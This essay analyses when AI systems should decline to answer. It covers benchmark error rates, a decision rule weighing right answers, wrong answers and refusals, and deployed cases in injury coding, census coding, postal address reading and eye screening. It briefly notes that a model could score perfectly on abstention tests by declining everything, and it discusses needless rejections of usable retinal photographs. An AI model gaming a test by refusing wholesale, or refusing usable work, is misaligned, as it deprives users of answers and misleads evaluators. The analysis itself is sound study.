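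*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to decline when it can't. If so, the generator already contains the information a scorer needs, and a probe could use it to withhold answers that the model would otherwise give.

A model could get a perfect score on such tests by declining everything, so the score means little without the model's coverage on ordinary questions.

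### From benchmark scores to a 5% error rate

Each row in the tables above is one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. It shows how often the model was wrong at the decline rate its developer chose, but not how fast the error rate would fall if the model declined more often. Fable 5.2's published counts would be the same whether its scorer identified most of the model's remaining errors or gave them the same high confidence as its right answers.

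Results at different reasoning settings do not fill this gap, because more reasoning also changes the answers. The settings are closer to different generators than to different thresholds. At its three highest settings, Fable 5.2 has accuracies of 79%, 78% and 77% and net scores of 67, 65 and 64. It answers about 90% of questions at all three and gets 12% or 13% of all questions wrong.

The questions are also much harder than average, by design. SimpleQA's developers wanted questions that leading models would often miss. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that started with facts of interest to many users, then kept only the questions that were still difficult for models. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary questions right. If a benchmark drops 900 easy ones that it answered correctly, the model gets 50 of the remaining 100 right. To meet a 5% error target, the same model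 doesn't have to decline any questions on the full set, but it has to decline at least 47.4% of them on the benchmark. The minimums in the tables are therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would have to decline in everyday use.

Memorization seems to be a smaller concern for AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

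Grading errors matter more as models improve. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, and offers 1,000 filtered and corrected questions and better instructions for the language model that grades answers. For a model with a selective risk of 54%, a few wrong reference answers hardly matter. But if a model's true risk is 2% and the grader marks 3% of its correct answers as wrong, the measured risk is 4.9%, and most of the measured errors are grading errors.

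Partial answers cause a similar problem. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions, but its right and wrong answers add up to 91.0%, so its answers to the other 2.4% of questions were presumably partly right. Counting them as wrong raises its selective risk from 26% to 28%. A difference of that size could determine whether a model meets a 5% target.

Small corrections can also change a low error rate a lot. Fortune found that on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revised the model's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. The revision halved Astra's reported rate without any change to the model. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

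## What selective answering is worth, and what systems in use show

Whether a 5% error rate is worth declining half of all questions depends on what right answers, wrong answers and refusals are worth to the user. Let *v* be the gain from a right answer, *l* the loss from a wrong one and *k* the cost of declining, all in the same unit. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average, and declining is worth −*k*. The system should therefore answer when

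*p* ≥ (*l* − *k*) / (*v* + *l*)

This is Chow's rule with an added gain for right answers. The benchmark penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose is the case with *v* = 1 and *k* = 0.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and declining scores 0, so the cut-off is 0.9. The smooth generator, whose probabilities of being right spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, exceeds this cut-off on 20% of questions and gets 95% of those right. Each answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, so the system is worth 0.10 per question asked. With the split generator, 60% of answers are certain to be right and the rest fall below the cut-off, so the system is worth 0.60. Under perfect ordering, a system with either generator would be worth 0.75. If it answered every question, it would be worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.50, and users would be better off without it.

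Both generators have a base accuracy of 75%, but one is worth six times as much as the other when the system can decline to answer. An error target can also reduce this value. If the system with the split generator releases as many guesses as a 5% error target allows, its value drops from 0.60 to 0.33.

### What happens after the system declines

In many real systems, someone or something else takes over when the machine declines. Suppose this fallback gives the right answer with probability *q* and costs *c* to use. Declining is then worth *qv* − (1 − *q*)*l* − *c*, and the rule becomes

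*p* ≥ *q* − *c* / (*v* + *l*)

The machine should answer if its probability of being right is at least the fallback's probability minus an allowance for the fallback's cost. With the same gain and loss as before, a person who is right 98% of the time and costs 0.3 per question is worth 0.98 − 0.18 − 0.3 = 0.5. The cost of declining, *k*, is therefore −0.5, and the cut-off rises to 0.95.

| After the system declines | *k* | Cut-off | Always declining | Smooth generator | Split generator | Perfect ordering |
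|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good, cheap person answers | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The user suffers a delay | 1 | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The user has nowhere else to turn | 4 | 0.50 | −4.00 | −1.50 | −1.00 | −0.25 |

When the good, cheap person is available, the smooth generator adds less than 0.03 per question to what the person would achieve alone, which may not cover the cost of the software. The split generator adds 0.30. In the last row, the system with the smooth generator should answer every question, although a quarter of its answers are wrong, because declining is worse.

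The fallback can also be a stronger model. At these stakes, a model that gets 90% of the declined questions right is worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 before its running costs, so it would help only if it could decline some questions too. The accuracy of any fallback, whether a model or a person, has to be measured on the declined questions, which are usually harder than average.

### Coding injury reports

Each year, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short descriptions of workplace injuries, such as a nurse straining their back while catching a patient, and gives each one up to six codes for the occupation, the type of injury and so on. People did all of this coding until 2014. Since then, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, a model has proposed codes, and the bureau uses a proposed code if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. People code the rest,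 although they are less accurate than the model.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the coverage for each type of code. The table leaves out two of the six types and the year 2015.

| Survey year | Model | Occupation | Nature of injury | Source of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | logistic regression | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
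| 2016 | logistic regression | 75% | 70% | 25% | 14% |
| 2017 | logistic regression | 77% | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| 2018 | first neural network | 86% | 94% | 74% | 59% |
| 2019 | first neural network | 90% | 94% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | first neural network | 65% | 73% | 50% | 66% |
| 2021 | transformer | 81% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 2022 | transformer | 83% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| 2023 | transformer | 89% | 72% | 84% | 81% |

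To measure accuracy, the bureau had experts recode 1,000 old cases without seeing the original codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) reports that the original human coders were right on 68% of occupations, logistic regression on 75% and a neural network on 79%. For the event that caused the injury, the figures were 52%, 61% and 70%. Averaged over all six types of code, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than people.

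These accuracies set a minimum error rate. If the network was right on 78.6% of occupations and the bureau accepted 86% of its codes in 2018, then at least 8.6% of the accepted codes were wrong, even if every correct code was ranked above every wrong one. This figure is approximate because the test cases date from 2011. A system that had to meet a 5% error target could not have accepted nearly as many codes, but the bureau was replacing coders who got about a third of occupations wrong.

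Improving the model would not fix some of these errors. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two codes. Pairs of experts who coded the same cases agreed only 70% of the time.

*Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a later set of slides by Measure, describes how the bureau chooses its threshold. The bureau tries every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the model's code for cases above it and the human code for cases below it, and picks the one whose combined codes agree most often with the experts. This amounts to the fallback rule with *c* = 0, except that the bureau finds the cut-off by experiment instead of estimating *q*. The method ignores the cost of labor, so any saving is in addition to the gain in accuracy.

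Both better models and a greater willingness to use them seem to have raised coverage. Between 2014 and 2016, coverage of occupations rose from 26% to 75% with the same type of model. The bureau first used the model only to review human codes, then gradually expanded its use (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). More training data may have helped, but most of this early growth probably came from the bureau accepting more of the model's codes. In 2018 the bureau introduced its first neural network, and coverage of the nature of injury rose from 70% to 94%. The bureau does not publish its thresholds, so the two causes are hard to separate. Accepting more of the model's codes did not necessarily lower standards, because the human codes they replaced contained more errors on average.

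Coverage fell twice, both times because the coding task changed. In 2020 the bureau had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", since the model had never seen such cases. In 2023 it adopted a new classification of injuries and could convert its old training data only imperfectly. Coverage of all codes fell from about 92% to 81% that year, while coverage of occupations, which have a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%.

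### Coding jobs at the Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau has a similar task but more accurate coders. Its American Community Survey asks people to describe their work, and every year the bureau must turn more than two million answers into industry and occupation codes. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bureau replaced an older program with a fine-tuned version of Meta's language model Llama in late 2025.

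| | Older program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Industry coded automatically | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation coded automatically | 43% | 68% |
| Both coded automatically | 28% | 52% |

In the older process, both codes went to a person if either scored too low, so coverage was much lower for complete cases than for single codes. If the two decisions, with 70% and 68% coverage, were independent, only 48% of cases would be fully coded. The actual figure of 52% means doubtful industries and doubtful occupations tend to occur in the same cases. Any system that needs several answers at once, such as one that fills in a form, loses coverage in this way.

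The language model's threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, the same rate the bureau allows its human coders. Scores from two different models need not mean the same thing, so the older program's higher threshold, about 0.88, does not show that the bureau lowered its standards. Comparing the two error rates would show whether it did, but Beckhusen and colleagues give only the new one. Complete cases rose by 24 points after the change of model, with the error rate at the limit for human coders, which suggests that most of the growth came from better answers or better scores.

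The threshold also implies a price for hand coding. If the scores are calibrated, the least certain codes that pass have an 18% chance of being wrong, three times the 6% limit for people. By the fallback rule, a cut-off of 0.82 with *q* = 0.94 is right if coding a case by hand costs 0.12 × (*v* + *l*). At that price, the bureau should be willing to pay for at most about eight hand-coded cases to turn one wrong code into a right one. If people are less accurate on the cases the model finds hard, the implied price is lower.

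The new system sends about 500,000 fewer cases a year to people. It takes six hours to run instead of 20 minutes, but the extra running time is small compared with the human work it saves.

### Addresses that machines cannot read

Chow's reading machine of 1957 could send a rejected character to a human inspector. The US Postal Service built the same arrangement nationwide. When its machines can't read an address, they send a picture of it to a remote encoding center, where an employee types in the missing information. The machines then sort the letter as usual.

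In 1997 the machines could read less than 2% of handwritten addresses, according to the Postal Service paper *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003). In 1999 they sorted about 53% of hand-addressed mail, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999). By 2003 they could read about 80% of handwritten addresses and over 87% of all addresses, printed and handwritten. The figure for all addresses is now about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024).

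| | Peak | 2003 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding centers | 55 | 20 | 1 |
| Employees | 32,000 | 11,000 | more than 730 |
| Images per year | 24 billion | 6 billion | about 0.8 billion |

The number of images has fallen partly because the machines read better, but also because people send far fewer handwritten letters than they did in the 1990s, which makes the mail easier to read.

The Postal Service had a strong reason to pay for coverage. In 2001 people still sorted about 8% of letters entirely by hand, and USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* attributes half of the labor cost of processing letters to that 8%. A machine could sort a letter for a tenth of the cost, so moving one letter in a hundred from hand sorting to machines would have cut the total labor cost by about 5%. Some of the hand-sorted letters were too thick or too flimsy for the machines, so a better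 reader alone could not have moved all of them.

A supplier paid only for coverage could make its machine guess. The Postal Service avoided this by setting separate dollar values for improvements in the read rate and reductions in errors, and by paying suppliers only for improvements they had demonstrated. Its contracts thus applied the value formula. One such program was expected to raise the read rate by eight percentage points and cut the error rate by up to half, according to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*. USPS's *Postal Operations* records that in 2004 the share of letters the machines could encode passed 90% while the error rate fell "by 1 percent". These accounts do not give the error rate itself, but coverage and accuracy seem to have risen together, which suggests that the growth came from better machines rather than looser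 standards.

### Photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and a photograph of the retina often shows the damage early enough to treat it. Software can grade these photographs, but it declines if the quality is too poor. The score here measures the quality of the photograph, so it is not a direct measure of the software's confidence in its diagnosis.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's system in eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to photograph patients' eyes in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of all the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Thailand had about 200 retinal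 specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so this fallback used scarce specialist time.

The researchers made declining to answer less burdensome without changing the threshold. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that they changed the study's rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records. Patients then had to travel only if they needed to. This lowered *k* in the formula and left coverage unchanged.

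Google's system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs taken between 2019 and 2023. The system called 20.9% of them ungradable and eye specialists called 13.1% ungradable, so at least 37% of the photographs the system rejected were good enough for a specialist to grade. Among the photographs it graded, the system detected 97% of severe cases. It graded the other 3% as moderate, so it still sent those patients to a doctor.

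The rejection rates in India and Thailand are close, so there is no sign that coverage grew, although the clinics and patients differ. Brant and colleagues say they set the quality threshold to favor accurate diagnoses and that a hospital could choose a different one.

A much lower rejection rate is not necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a different program, at a health center elsewhere in India, accepted 99.5% of eyes. Human graders found 7.3% of the same eyes ungradable, and many of those had cataracts, which can hide the retina. The program graded nearly all of that 7.3%, so its high coverage came at least partly from a looser standard.

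The measured performance of such a system depends on how a study counts the patients it declines. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy to receive US approval, on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes center. Staff did not use eye drops to widen the pupils, so good photographs were harder to take. IDx-DR rejected 25.5% of patients for poor image quality, and another 7.8% had no complete set of photographs.

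Of the 313 patients with more than mild disease, IDx-DR graded 183 and caught 165 of them. That is 90% of those it graded, but only 53% of all 313 if the declined patients go home. If the center instead sends every declined patient to an eye doctor and they all keep their appointments, 94% of the 313 see a doctor and only the 18 that IDx-DR graded wrongly are missed.

To reach that 94%, the center would have to refer 900 patients, 571 of them only because the system gave no result. Doctors would still examine 48% fewer patients than if they saw everyone.

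Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which scores every photograph, however poor. With its standard settings, RetCAD missed far more disease than IDx-DR. When they lowered the score at which RetCAD refers a patient, it missed about as many cases as IDx-DR and referred only 766 patients. They chose the new setting using the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on other patients. Still, many of the photographs that IDx-DR rejected seem to have contained usable information.

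### Who gets declined, and who gets wrong answers

Some groups of patients are refused more often than others. In the Indian sample, Google's system rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger patients. Older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not widen fully, so part of this difference comes from their eyes rather than the software. In the German study, IDx-DR gave no result for 42% of patients with more than mild disease and 31% of the others, so the patients who most needed the test were more likely to depend on the fallback.

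The answers a system gives can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts, each with a misleading clue that works for most examples but fails for some groups. For instance, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

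As the classifiers declined more, average accuracy rose on all five collections. The group with the lowest accuracy gained much less or nothing:

- On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, declining half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more.
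- On the other three, including the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Jones and colleagues compared these results with those of a hypothetical system that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifiers but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did worse on the worst group than the hypothetical system did. Declining to answer therefore widened the gaps between groups more than differences in base accuracy alone would have.

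They explain this with the margin, which is the classifier's confidence when its answer is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers whose margin is close to zero. Suppose a large group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a small group's follow the same curve with a mean of −0.25. The classifier is right on 84% of the large group and 40% of the small one. With a confidence threshold of 1, 96% of the answers it gives for the large group are right, but only 32% of those for the small group are. Most of the small group's confident answers are wrong, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

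Jones and colleagues prove that a group's accuracy at full coverage determines whether declining to answer helps or harms that group, provided the curve is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape, as the bell curve does. Users may never notice the harm, because the overall error rate keeps falling as the system declines more often.

The remedy they tested changes the generator by training it with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so that the groups end up with similar accuracies at full coverage. Declining to answer then improved accuracy for every group. Group DRO requires the developer to know which group each training example belongs to, and developers often don't. Setting a separate threshold for each group would also require knowing each input's group when the system is in use, and no threshold can give good accuracy for a group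 whose most confident answers are mostly wrong.

### How users react to "I don't know"

A common commercial objection to declining is that people expect a chatbot to answer, and if it often says "I don't know", they may switch to one that guesses.

In several of the systems above, the public never sees a refusal. People who post letters aren't told when a machine fails to read the address, and people who fill in census forms aren't told when a model had low confidence in classifying their occupation. The Postal Service could use machines that read almost no handwriting because its employees read the rest. A chatbot could hide many of its refusals in the same way by passing doubtful questions to a search tool, a stronger model or a person, with some added expense and delay.

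In the Thai clinics, users did see the refusals, and many disliked them. According to the MIT Technology Review article, nurses were most frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and the extra appointment was unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs so that the system would accept them. But nurses and patients valued the quick results when they got them, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own with the system's help. Their complaints were largely about unnecessary refusals and the trips that followed, and having a specialist review the rejected photographs dealt with both. This is limited evidence about chatbots, because nurses in a trial can't switch to a competitor.

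The value formula can include the commercial objection. If users who get no answer sometimes leave, the lost business is part of *k*, the cost of declining. In the example with *v* = 1 and *l* = 9, adding 1 to *k* lowers the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8, so the system should answer more often. But users may also leave after discovering that an answer was wrong. If that adds 5 to *l*, the cut-off goes back up to 0.87. A company that counts only the users it loses through refusals will set its cut-off too low. It may be tempted to do so because users notice a refusal at once, while many never find out that an answer was wrong.

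The objection also tends to assume that chatbots would have to decline as often in everyday use as they do on benchmarks designed to be hard, such as SimpleQA. If the generator gets 95% of everyday questions right, the system must decline at least 4% of them to meet a 1% error target, and few users would mind that. A system with a real scorer would need to decline more, and with a generator like the smooth one it could be many times more.
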